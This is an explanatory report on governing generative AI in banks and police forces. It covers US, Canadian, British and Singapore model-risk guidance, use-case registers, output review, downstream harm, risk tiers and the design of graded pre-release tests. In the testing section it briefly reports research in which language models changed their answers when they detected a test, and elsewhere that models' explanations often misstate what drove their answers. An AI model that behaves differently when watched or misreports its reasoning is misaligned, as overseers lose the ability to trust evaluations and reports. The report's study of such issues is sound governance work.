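# Governance of Generative AI: Output Review and Downstream Impact Assessment

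## How predictive models are governed and what generative models change

Governance of generative AI means deciding what a generative model may do on an organisation's behalf, checking what it produces and finding out how its use affects people. Banks, police forces and other organisations already had procedures for predictive models, which developers train for one task and which return a score, an estimate or a label, such as the chance that a borrower will default or whether two photographs show the same face. A general-purpose generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, code, images or actions on request, across tasks that nobody fixed in advance, so procedures written for predictive models only partly suit it.

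The older procedures are easiest to see in banking, where US supervisors have published guidance on validating models since at least 2000. The wider discipline of validating, monitoring and controlling models is called model risk management. Its clearest current statement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually cited as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance excludes generative models, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Its principles still apply to predictive models, as the OCC (2026) confirmed in a later framework for its examiners.

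Suppose a bank has two systems (the figures here are invented). One is a score that estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default within a year. The other is an assistant, built on a general-purpose generative model, that drafts 10,000 replies a month to customer complaints. Two percent of those drafts, or 200 a month, are materially wrong, meaning they contain an error that could change what the reader decides or receives.

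### The governance cycle for a predictive model

The three agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The default score clearly meets this definition, but a sum in a spreadsheet does not, nor does software that follows fixed rules without such theory. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) already assumed that a model produces numbers. Even a method that relied on expert judgement could qualify, provided its output was "quantitative in nature".

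Work on the score begins with a statement of purpose. The bank might write that the score estimates the chance of default within twelve months on personal loans of up to $50,000, for loan officers deciding applications. Developers use this statement to choose which past loans to learn from, and testers use it to decide what to measure. It also makes misuse recognisable. If someone later wants to score small businesses, the agencies advise analysing the new use and reviewing the existing controls again.

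The bank then records the score in its inventory of models. SR 26-2 asks only for enough information to understand the risks. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is more specific. Under the guideline, which takes effect in May 2027, the entry for any model of more than negligible risk lists its owner, developer, reviewer, approver, version, data sources, dependencies, known limitations, approved uses and next review date.

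How much scrutiny the score then receives depends largely on its materiality, which the US agencies base on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the output, and a bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the output is used for; a model used to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk ranks higher than one that is not. Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A bank must assess both to judge the overall risk. The default score affects every personal loan, so it gets full scrutiny, while a model that forecasts queues at branches may need little more than an inventory entry and an occasional check that nobody has started to use it for something more important.

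Developers are the first to test the score. They test it on borrowers whose records they held back during training (out-of-sample testing) and on loans from after the training period (out-of-time testing), because a score can fit its training data closely and still predict poorly for other borrowers or in later years.

The next step is validation, which assesses whether the model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. The agencies allow earlier use in urgent cases, but the bank should limit that use or monitor the model more closely until validation is complete. SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. To judge conceptual soundness, validators examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. For example, they might check whether the training loans all date from years of economic growth.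 Where theory offers little guidance, they can compare the model with other models or use methods that show which inputs drive its results. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring tracks the model in use as products, clients and markets change.

All of this is worth little if the people who do it cannot get anything changed. The agencies therefore ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are sufficiently independent of those who built it, and have the standing to force a change. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC proposed a practical sign of such standing: a pattern of cases in which the bank altered a model, or its use, because of what validators found. The 2026 text puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on reporting lines. Even a validator who reports to a separate department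 would not satisfy either version if their findings never delayed a launch.

SR 26-2 mentions approval only in passing, but the Canadian guideline describes the step. An approver, often a committee, decides whether the model suits its intended use and affirms its risk rating. OSFI lets the approver accept a model with known weaknesses if something compensates for them. For example, the committee might approve the default score on condition that loan officers decide applications from self-employed people without using the score.

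Once the score is in use, the bank compares its performance with thresholds set beforehand. It also tracks overrides, when a loan officer sets the score aside. The 2011 guidance treated a high override rate as a sign that the model needed revision. Canada has a separate procedure for retiring a model, whereas SR 26-2 does not describe retirement as a step. Under the Canadian procedure, the institution warns everyone who relies on the model, keeps the old version and its documents for a set period as a fallback, and watches for downstream effects, for instance in a pricing system that used the score as an input.

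### Checking a score and checking a reply

Outcomes analysis depends more than any other part of the cycle on the output being a number. Its standard form is back-testing, in which validators compare forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. Suppose the score gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default within a year. If the score is right and borrowers default independently of one another, the number of defaults that year should fall between about 28 and 52 with 95% probability, so 70 defaults would be cause for alarm but 45 would not. A single default does not show that the score is wrong, because back-testing evaluates the model across many forecasts.

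The method has limitations. Borrowers do not default independently in a recession, so a careful validator would widen the range. Because a year is a long wait, the bank will want earlier signals such as missed first payments. It also never learns how the applicants it rejected would have behaved. But for every loan it made, the bank's own payment records contain the ground truth (the correct answer against which a checker can score an output), so establishing it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

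A customer might complain that the bank charged her $35 for a late payment, although its app was down on the due date. A good reply could open with the apology or the refund and run to three sentences or twelve, so there is no list of correct replies to compare a draft with. The assistant might write that the payment was due on 3 March, that it arrived on 4 March, and that the customer's agreement sets a $35 fee for late payment, but omit that the bank refunds such fees when its own systems fail. Every statement in that draft is true, but the draft is materially wrong because it leads the customer to conclude that she has no claim.

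The bank does not learn of the error from later events either. If the customer gives up, the complaint closes, and the bank's records can look the same as if she had been satisfied.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) attributes this difficulty to measurement itself. The paper is about policing and argues from existing literature, without new measurements. It points out that measuring a quality requires first specifying it precisely enough to count. A text's fitness for use, however, depends on its factual soundness, completeness, framing and relevance, and the weight of each varies with the task and the reader. Even in programming, where measurement should be easy, programs that passed their automated tests were often still unfit for use, according to work by Rein (2025) that the paper cites.

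Relins and Birks conclude from this that nobody can quantify accuracy over unbounded outputs. That conclusion is too strong for the bank, because complaint replies are not unbounded. Staff can define what counts as materially wrong, read a random sample of drafts and count the errors, and the 2% figure could come from such a count. Unlike a default rate, though, the figure holds only for one use, one definition of error and one version of the model, and staff have to spend time reading drafts to produce it. Relins and Birks are more convincing when they make the narrower claim that findings from one deployment transfer poorly to the next, so each organisation has to gather its own evidence in operation.

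### What else changes

The default score and the complaints assistant also differ in how much work the bank had to do before using them. To build the default score, the bank had to name a task, collect labelled examples and measure errors. Relins and Birks observe that this work is much of what makes a model safe to govern, whether or not the developers think of it that way. It was also slow and expensive, which kept the number of models low enough for reviewers to keep up. The complaints assistant came with no defined task. The bank could use it without characterising the job or measuring anything, so governance questions were left until afterwards and could be forgotten.

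Adding a new use takes almost no work, for the same reason. A team leader who wants the assistant to rank complaints by urgency, or to suggest compensation, only has to write a prompt. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the US bank Wells Fargo call this "usage risk": a model that can serve many purposes gradually gets used for ones its owners haven't approved. This is a practical problem for any model inventory, because a single entry may cover three uses with quite different consequences.

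A generative model's output can also vary when the input stays the same, whereas ordinary software computes the same default score each time for the same application. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next fragment of text, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports results for two small models of an earlier generation. With identical prompts at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. With slightly altered prompts, the shares rose to 57% and 27%, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer.

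The consistency of a model's output depends on the task as well as the model. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. Database queries stayed the same from run to run even with a little randomness allowed, while answers to questions about company filings matched in only a quarter to three quarters of runs. At temperature zero, two small models matched in every run and one much larger model matched in 12.5% of runs. The paper proposes a tier system based on these results, in which only small models suit all regulated tasks, but the evidence is limited for such a broad conclusion. By the paper's own interval formula, 16 matches out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. Only one model represents the largest size. Khatchadourian and Franco also both work at IBM, which makes one of the two models with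 perfect scores.

This variation is partly a matter of engineering. Khatchadourian and Franco recount an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one large model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different completions. The lab found that the main cause was how servers group requests into batches. Software can remove that cause, but the model then runs more slowly. For SGLang, a program for running language models, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average loss of speed at about 34%. Repeatable output helps an auditor reconstruct a decision. It helps the complaints team less, because customers rarely send the same letter twice and a repeatable answer can still be wrong. The sensitivity to small changes in the prompt is more worrying, since two customers with the same grievance will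 word it differently and may receive different answers about their money. Even there, a count of distinct texts overstates the problem, because "we are sorry" and "we apologise" count as different outputs.

A reviewer is more likely to ask what a score of 0.04 means than to question a courteous, well-organised letter. Relins and Birks see a loss of accountability in this, because the reviewer trusts the draft as if a colleague had written it. They cite a study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those models were deliberately made more persuasive, so the finding does not show that the bank's better-written drafts contain more errors, only that good writing is poor evidence of a correct answer. The reviewer also cannot establish that an answer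 is correct by asking the assistant for its reasons. Relins and Birks point to experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), in which models' explanations often did not reflect what had determined their answers.

Finally, the bank built its score itself, but its assistant runs on a model from a supplier, the organisation that develops the model and offers it to others. The supplier holds the training data and the design, and can change them. The bank is the deployer, which uses the model in its own work. Validation of conceptual soundness suffers most, because validators cannot inspect choices that the supplier has not disclosed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of the training data behind such models, given its volume, and suggest reviewing the published literature on the chosen model as a partial solution.

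Some uses of a generative model raise fewer of these problems. Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate bounded outputs, such as a classification or an answer lifted from a document, from newly written text. If the bank uses the same model to read the date from a complaint form, the date on the form is the ground truth, and a tester can compute an error rate much as for any predictive model. Relins and Birks would still not call this use predictive AI. They hold that the classification should depend on the model, not on how it is packaged, and that one generative step makes the whole chain generative for assurance purposes. Both positions are right in part. Whether there is a correct answer to test against depends on the task, but the supplier's control, the sensitivity to wording and the ease of adding a new use come with the model, even when the task is as small as reading a date.

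### From an output to its effect

Output review is any check, by software or by people, of what a model produced, before or after someone uses it. Downstream impact is what happens to people and institutions because someone used the output. For the default score, a single check covers both fairly well, because a default is both the outcome used to grade the forecast and a large part of the harm the bank wants to avoid. The complaints assistant needs separate checks. A reviewer can notice that the draft about the late fee leaves out the refund without learning what happened to the customer, and the bank could learn that she closed her account without connecting that to the draft.

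A generated text causes harm through a reader who makes a decision based on it. A member of staff sends the draft to the customer, who reads it, decides not to pursue the matter, and is left $35 worse off. If the bank also files the draft as the summary of her case, a manager looking for patterns will see a customer who paid late and no sign of a failed app, and may decide that the app needs no attention. Relins and Birks describe a similar case in policing, where a summary of an incident report looks like a clerical convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. The stakes depend on the path an output takes through an organisation, which the people who approved the tool may not have foreseen.

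Model risk management covers this path only partly. In SR 26-2 the agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are losses, accounting errors and poor management decisions at the bank itself. OSFI includes effects on customers among the factors in a model's risk rating, but it also defines the risk by its consequences for the institution. A customer's lost $35 is a small gain for the bank, so under these definitions it counts as a risk only if it leads to consequences for the bank, such as a complaint to a regulator.

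Using the same validation terms for both kinds of model can hide the gap. Bhattacharyya and colleagues apply the three parts of the 2011 scheme to generative models. Under outcomes analysis they list performance metrics, replication of outputs, robustness, error patterns, and the detection of false statements and offensive language. These tests are sensible, but they all examine how the model behaves or what it writes. As listed, none compares the text with what happened afterwards, the way outcomes analysis does for the default score, so a bank could complete them all without learning what happened to its customers.

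Suppose that staff catch half of the 200 materially wrong drafts each month before sending them, and that three in ten of the customers who receive the rest act on the error. Roughly thirty people a month are then worse off. Output review can supply the first two figures, the error rate and the share that staff catch. It can't supply the third, which depends on what customers do with the letter. The severity of the harm also varies. Most of the thirty may lose a $35 fee, while one may wrongly believe, because the bank told her so, that the deadline for taking her case to an ombudsman has passed.

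## Approving uses as well as models

An organisation that uses a general-purpose model has to approve use cases as well as the model itself. A use case is a defined task, together with its users and the people it affects. When the bank's committee approves the default score, it approves nearly everything the bank will do with it, because a probability of default is of little use outside lending. Approving the model behind the complaints assistant covers much less. The committee can examine the supplier, the contract and the protection of customer data once, and those findings hold for every task. But it has to assess separately how well the assistant answers complaints about fees, summarises a dispute or decides who gets a refund, because each task has its own typical errors and those errors harm different people.

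### Registering and permitting uses

Organisations can track use cases in a register, much as banks keep an inventory of models, though one model may have dozens of entries. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of US guidance for bank examiners, lists what a bank may record for each system before it goes live and after any material change. The record can state what the system is and is not for, who may use it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it may take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it.

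The entry for the complaints assistant might read as follows. The assistant drafts replies to complaints about fees on personal accounts, but not replies about suspected fraud, bereavement or debt collection. Sixty named members of the complaints team may use it. It may read the customer's agreement and payment history, but it cannot send anything. If the customer mentions a lawyer or the ombudsman, a senior colleague writes the reply without the assistant.

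The list of excluded tasks matters most because the assistant will readily answer a letter about fraud, and a busy employee could reasonably assume that permission to draft replies covers it. A model that scores default risk needs no such exclusion because it cannot write replies.

Someone also has to decide how broadly to define each use case. An entry for "drafting customer correspondence" would permit almost anything, while a separate entry for every prompt would overwhelm the people who maintain the register. A workable rule is to open a new entry whenever there is a change in who reads the output, what decision it informs, what data it draws on or what action it triggers. Under this rule, rewording the prompt for fee complaints would not need a new entry, but using the same prompt to suggest compensation would.

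Each entry needs an owner. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, proposes a test for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. The test is whether an executive, if asked by a regulator, could name the person accountable for each agent in the bank's critical processes without first making a phone call. Naming a committee or department would not pass.

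A register covers only the uses that people report. Relins and Birks attribute the spread of general-purpose models in policing as much to individual practitioners as to formal rollouts. They cite a survey of British public sector professionals by Bright and colleagues (2024). A bank can detect some unreported uses by issuing a separate access key for each registered use and keeping the requests. A reviewer can then sample the requests and find the team leader who has been pasting in fraud cases. The bank still won't see what an employee types into a chatbot on a personal phone.

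### What US supervisors ask of banks

In 2021, the OCC added a booklet on model risk, which referred to AI, to its handbook for examiners. US banks could look to this booklet and the 2011 guidance until April 2026, when the agencies replaced the guidance with SR 26-2 and the OCC withdrew the booklet on the same day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced SR 26-2, says the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models, "in the near future".

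Banks still had to manage the risk after the exclusion. The OCC has since told its examiners that AI can add to banks' existing operational, compliance and credit risks, and that a bank should identify, measure, monitor and control AI's contribution under its ordinary risk management framework. If a letter misstates a customer's right to a refund, the bank has a compliance problem whether an employee or a model wrote it. But banks no longer have a text explaining how to validate such a model.

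On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued part of a replacement, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The title comes from an executive order of autumn 2026 that made "super intelligence" the government's term for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The term therefore covers systems that do not surpass human experts, such as the bank's complaints assistant.

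The framework has sixteen components, starting with permitted use. The OCC's central suggestion is that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (how much deciding and acting the bank has handed over to the system), rather than by the technology's sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Software that only follows fixed rules does not count as a model under SR 26-2.

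Morrison Foerster lists factors that may enter the classification, including how serious the decision is, whether anyone can reverse it, the effect on customers and on the bank's finances, the sensitivity of the data, the breadth of the system's permissions and its connections to other systems. The OCC adds an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have taken a similar approach. Their umbrella group published risk tiers in September, along with questions and documents that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

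According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC considers that certain principles from older model risk management practice "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may have to adapt how much, how often and how independently it checks a system, depending on the consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, how much its output varies between runs, and how far it relies on a supplier that keeps updating the model. For instance, a bank would learn little from an annual validation of an assistant whose supplier replaces the underlying model every three months.

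The OCC's framework contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Almost every suggestion is worded with "may" or "could". Even so, a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has a good reason to prepare an answer, and Morrison Foerster briefed its clients on the framework within ten days to help them prepare.

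The two US documents fit together awkwardly because the OCC ranks generative systems by consequence, but which document applies depends on the technology. If the bank reads dates from complaint forms with a small model trained for that job, SR 26-2 covers the model. If it switches to a general-purpose model, SR 26-2 no longer applies and the examiners' framework is the closer fit, although the task, the errors and the affected customers are the same.

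### Keeping one framework for every model

Other supervisors have avoided this split. Canada's Guideline E-23 includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The definition requires only that a model turn input data into results, and a drafted letter can count as a result. A Canadian bank would enter the default score and the complaints assistant in the same inventory, rate both for risk and submit them for approval.

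Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority chose a similarly broad definition in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which was published in 2023 and took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Under SS1/23 a model's output may be quantitative or qualitative, whereas the US agencies require "quantitative estimates". Including qualitative output brings text within the definition, although the authority's methods for testing models were developed for numerical output.

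In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The guidelines apply to AI rather than to models in general, and cover predictive models, generative models and agents together. Institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on the output. This resembles the OCC's approach to ranking, but the Singapore proposal has no separate regime for older kinds of AI.

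The fullest argument for extending model risk management to generative models comes from industry. Google's *Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), which Google Cloud wrote with the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, starts from the fact that existing frameworks consist of principles. A principle such as "test the model before relying on it" does not depend on what the model produces, so firms can adapt it and regulators need not build a new structure. Banks also already have committees, inventories and validators. The paper cites a US Treasury report in which most institutions said they based their controls on the OCC's model guidance.

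Google and the Alliance argue that using generative AI should not by itself make a system high-risk. They would rank each use by whether it faces customers, whether it handles sensitive data, how it affects individuals, whether the business could run without it and how uncertain its outputs are. The rank would determine where a person must approve the output. They also ask regulators to give less weight to explanations of how a model works and more to tests of how it performs. They are right about explanations, because models' stated reasons poorly reflect what determined their answers.

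Google sells AI models and cloud services to banks, and some of the paper's requests would benefit sellers. The paper calls the disclosure of a model's code "unnecessary and unhelpful" for judging whether documentation is sufficient, and warns that such demands would discourage suppliers from offering banks their best technology. Its figures on the benefits of generative AI include a revenue survey from Google Cloud. The paper offers no evidence that banks that extend their old procedures catch more wrong outputs than banks that do not.

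One of the paper's examples shows how an old procedure can continue without serving its purpose. The paper lists BLEU, which scores a machine translation by its similarity to human translations, among the measures for evaluating a generative model. Suppose the bank used BLEU to score the reply about the $35 late fee against a correct reply. The draft that omits the refund would score well because it shares nearly all its wording with the correct letter. The bank would have a score, a threshold and a record of having tested the model, but the test would have missed an error that costs the customer $35.

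This objection is more to extending the framework carelessly than to extending it at all. But Google and the Alliance were referring to the 2011 framework, which US agencies have since replaced with guidance that does not cover generative models. Google and the Alliance's position is now closer to Canadian and British practice, though it still has support in the US. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued in September that examiners have some of the tools they need without new rules.

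A single framework makes it easier to record where one system feeds another, a practical advantage that the industry paper does not mention. If the assistant reads applicants' incomes from payslips and passes them to the default score, a bank with one inventory can record the connection in the entries for both systems. If separate teams run two regimes, each team may assume that the other has checked the payslips.

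### The case for separate rules

Relins and Birks think that stretching the old framework produces false assurance. Their July 2026 paper describes a "structural inversion", in which safety work that was once part of building a model becomes an optional extra. Governance documents still prescribe expert evaluation and human review. Relins and Birks argue that nobody can be an expert evaluator without agreed criteria, established methods or a body of earlier findings, and that a human reviewer cannot check an analysis properly without redoing it.

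They make four recommendations, each building on the one before:

- Governance documents should separate narrow AI, meaning models built for one task, from general-purpose AI, and should state which provisions apply to which.
- Where an organisation has the data and skills to solve a problem with a narrow tool, it should prefer that tool. If it chooses a general-purpose model instead, it should record why.
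- Police forces should pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods and findings that describe how the models behave in particular policing tasks.
- An independent body should produce that evidence and decide when it is sufficient.

The second recommendation would change what the bank buys. Suppose the bank wants to sort complaints into twelve categories and has 200,000 past complaints that staff have already sorted. It could train a small classifier, measure its errors in each category and keep the same version for years. Or it could have the assistant start sorting tomorrow with just a prompt. The bank can test both on the same past complaints, and if the assistant makes half as many errors, a strict preference for the narrow tool would mean misfiling twice as many complaints. The preference works well as a tie-breaker. The duty to write down why a general-purpose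 model is necessary takes almost no work and seems worth adopting whichever tool the bank chooses.

Relins and Birks argue for a pause before a force comes to depend on a tool. After that, they expect sunk costs, staff habits and public promises about productivity to make withdrawal difficult, whatever later evidence shows. They also expect new uses to multiply faster than anyone can evaluate them. Both claims are plausible, but the paper supports them with reasoning rather than measurement.

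If each deployment must generate its own evidence in operation, as Relins and Birks argue, a force that may not deploy a model will struggle to produce the evidence needed to end the pause. A trial could supply some of that evidence. The force could run the model on live cases without showing officers its output, then compare its summaries with those the officers wrote. This would measure the model's errors, but it wouldn't show how officers behave once they start to rely on the summaries, and much of the harm may arise from that reliance.

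The independent body that Relins and Birks propose would need concentrated expertise, independence from suppliers, police forces and government, and the power to forbid a use. It would also have to publish its methods. Its approval would lapse when the supplier changed the model, because evidence about one version does not establish how the next will behave. Relins and Birks acknowledge that no jurisdiction has such a body. In banking, supervisors already have legal authority over the institutions they examine, but the OCC has chosen, for now, to give its examiners considerations instead of standards.

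### Whether the model or the task decides the category

Under the first recommendation, any system built on a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose, however narrowly it is packaged. This prevents a supplier from presenting the same model as a "complaint date reader" to escape the stricter rules. But Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives a financial precedent for the danger of overly broad categories. In the early 2000s, investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low-risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of a complicated pool of mortgage securities.

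The same precedent is a reason not to treat every use of a generative model alike. For the date reader, staff compare 1,000 extracted dates with the original forms and find eight errors, a rate of 0.8%. The true rate probably lies between about 0.4% and 1.6%. The bank knows what a correct answer is and how often the system gets it wrong, and can check whether the errors cluster in handwritten forms. Relins and Birks say that the uncertainty of a predictive model is acceptable because developers have characterised it in this way, so the date reader meets their criterion.

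Their rule for chains of models gives an odder result. If a general-purpose model extracts applicants' incomes from payslips for the default score, the entire scoring system counts as general-purpose for assurance, even though the bank can back-test the score against repayments exactly as before. However, the score can now go wrong faster. The supplier might update its model and change how it reads overtime pay. The forecasts would get worse that day, but the bank would see no missed payments for months. The rule is right to treat this as a new thing to monitor, but the bank can still measure the score's accuracy.

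Relins and Birks's conditions for ending the pause also support approving uses as well as models. They ask for evidence about specific operational tasks, and their conclusion makes it a precondition for deployment "in specific use cases". A police force could gather that evidence for reading number plates off scanned forms long before anyone could gather it for assessing risk to a child. So even in their scheme, when a use may start depends on the task, although the model determines which questions come first.

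This suggests that a bank should keep register entries for both models and uses. The entry for a model would record what all its uses share, such as the supplier, version and contract, and a change to any of these would prompt a review of every use that depends on the model. The entry for a use would record whether there is a correct answer to test against. Uses that have one could go through something close to ordinary validation, while the rest would need slower methods that rely on people reading samples.

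### When a routine use becomes a serious one

Ranking by stakes requires an organisation to know the stakes. Relins and Birks doubt that organisations do, and their example of an incident summary that later guides a safeguarding decision is good reason for doubt. They also describe software that sorts incoming reports. It seems routine until someone notices that it has been putting one category of crime, which mostly affects one part of the population, at the bottom of the queue.

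The bank has the same problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant also summarises each of the month's 10,000 complaints for the case file, and that 100 of them come from people in serious trouble, such as a customer whose former partner is draining a joint account. If the summary leaves out the serious part in 5% of those cases, five people a month have a file that looks routine. If someone had asked what the summary was for when the bank registered the use, the answer would have been to save the team some reading.

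One response is to rank each use by the gravest decision its output could plausibly inform. This would catch the summaries, but applied strictly it would also put nearly everything in the top tier, since almost any document in a bank might reach someone making an important decision. Relins and Birks accept that result for policing and suggest treating the whole field as high-stakes, which avoids arguments about thresholds. But reviewers have limited time, and if a force gives an email about parking the same scrutiny as a summary of a child's injuries, the summary gets less than it needs.

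It is more useful to ask what prevents a routine output from influencing a serious decision, and to record the answer in the register. The bank could require whoever decides on support for customers in serious trouble to read the original letter. It could also have software search the letters for signs of trouble, so that noticing a case never depends on the summary alone. The summaries could then keep a low rank as long as those controls stay in place. If a manager later drops the requirement to save time, the rank goes up and the use returns to the committee.

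That answer works less well against another of their points, that a thousand minor uses may together change what an organisation knows about itself without any single register entry showing it. If the assistant writes the summaries, the replies and the monthly report on complaint trends, an error about the late-fee policy can appear in all three, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A bank can list the uses that share a model and check them together periodically, but there is little evidence on how well this would work.

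### Ranking three uses of the assistant

Suppose the bank sorts uses into three tiers. A low-tier use needs a register entry and occasional checks, a medium one needs testing and regular monitoring, and a high one needs independent testing and the committee's approval. The bank is considering the summaries, the draft replies and a new proposal, in which the assistant refunds late fees of up to $50 without asking anyone. Under the proposal, total refunds are limited to $20,000 a month, and every case the assistant would refuse goes to a member of staff.

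| Use | Agency handed over | Worst plausible result | Can the bank undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries for the case file | Very little; staff read them | Nobody notices a customer in serious trouble | Often not | High, or low if the people who decide on support read the original letters |
| Draft replies | Little; staff send them | A customer misses the deadline for going to the ombudsman | Usually not | High, or medium if software inserts fixed wording on deadlines and rights |
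| Refunds up to $50 | Full, within the limits | The bank pays out $20,000 in a month to people with no claim | Partly | Medium |

A ranking by transfer of agency alone would put the refunds first and the summaries last, but considering the consequences changes the order. Under the refund proposal, the assistant moves money without a person's approval, which deserves care, particularly once dishonest customers learn which phrases produce a refund. But the assistant's permissions cap the loss, the bank bears it, and no customer receives a refusal that nobody has read. If the bank removed the monthly limit, or let the assistant refuse refunds as well as grant them, the use would belong in the top tier.

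The draft replies rank higher than their modest purpose suggests because staff miss half of the 200 materially wrong drafts each month, and a few of those letters may cause a customer to lose a right that the bank cannot restore. When software inserts approved wording about deadlines, the model does not write that part of the letter. Most of the remaining errors involve small sums, which the bank can repay if it discovers the errors.

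## Testing a generative system before release

Once the bank has registered a use, it has to find out whether the assistant does the task well enough to start. For complaint replies, it can build a graded test by collecting complaints, having the assistant answer them, and asking people who know the bank's rules to mark the answers against written criteria. This test takes the place of back-testing, which the bank can use for the default score but not for complaint replies.

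The main US guidance on such tests comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement body. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) lists voluntary actions for organisations. The profile states that current tests before release may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use. It sets no sample sizes or error limits, so each organisation has to choose its own. In August 2026, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and took comments until 6 October. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, and does not replace the 2024 profile.

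### Writing the scoring guide

If the bank simply asks graders whether a reply is good, each will apply a private standard. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, recommends dropping general questions, such as whether a message is ethical, in favour of a list of specific statements that must be true of an acceptable message. Breeden, who runs the analytics firm Deep Future Analytics, proposes such lists for software that checks messages, but they suit human graders too. For the complaint about the $35 late fee, a guide might look like this:

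| The reply... | Draft that omits the refund | A failure makes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| gives the correct dates and amounts | Passes | Materially wrong |
| deals with the customer's reason for complaining | Fails: ignores the app failure | Materially wrong |
| offers every remedy the bank's policy provides | Fails: no refund | Materially wrong |
| promises nothing the policy rules out | Passes | Materially wrong |
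| is polite and easy to follow | Passes | Imperfect |

The third line catches an omission that a search for false statements would miss. A grader can apply it only by knowing what the policy provides in that situation, so a test case needs the account record and the relevant policy as well as the customer's letter. It also needs a short note from an experienced colleague that gives the right outcome, in this case a $35 refund, but doesn't prescribe the wording. NIST's profile suggests comparing outputs with known ground truth, and for a letter this note is about as close as the bank can get.

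### Choosing the cases

Most of the cases can come from a random sample of last year's complaints. That sample will contain few of the letters most likely to cause trouble, so the bank should deliberately add some, such as a complaint about a policy that changed last month, a letter with two grievances, or a letter in which the customer gives the wrong date. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, also chose cases deliberately when it tested chatbots' answers about the 2026 US elections. It put 400 prompts to each model about ten states, which it picked for reasons such as recent rule changes, litigation and past controversies over how they ran elections.

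Adding difficult cases to a test set raises the measured error rate. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of ordinary complaints wrong and 21% of difficult ones. If difficult complaints make up 45% of the test set, the measured error rate will be 10%. If they make up only 5% of the bank's mail, the error rate in use will be about 2%. Developers can use the test rate to see whether their changes help, but the committee needs the rate in use.

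The letters should also look real, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant family history left in. Breeden cites research in which language models changed their answers to personality questionnaires when they detected a test. A system may therefore give better replies to tidy, invented complaints than to those from real customers.

Developers will adjust the assistant's instructions until it does well on the cases they can see, much as a default score can fit its training data too closely. The bank should therefore hold back a second random sample of complaints that the developers never see, and test the assistant on it once, at the end.

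### Grading the replies

Two professional complaint handlers should grade each draft separately. NIST suggests that the people who run such exercises should not have worked directly on developing the model. The bank can also mix in letters its staff wrote, without labelling them, to learn how often people make the same errors.

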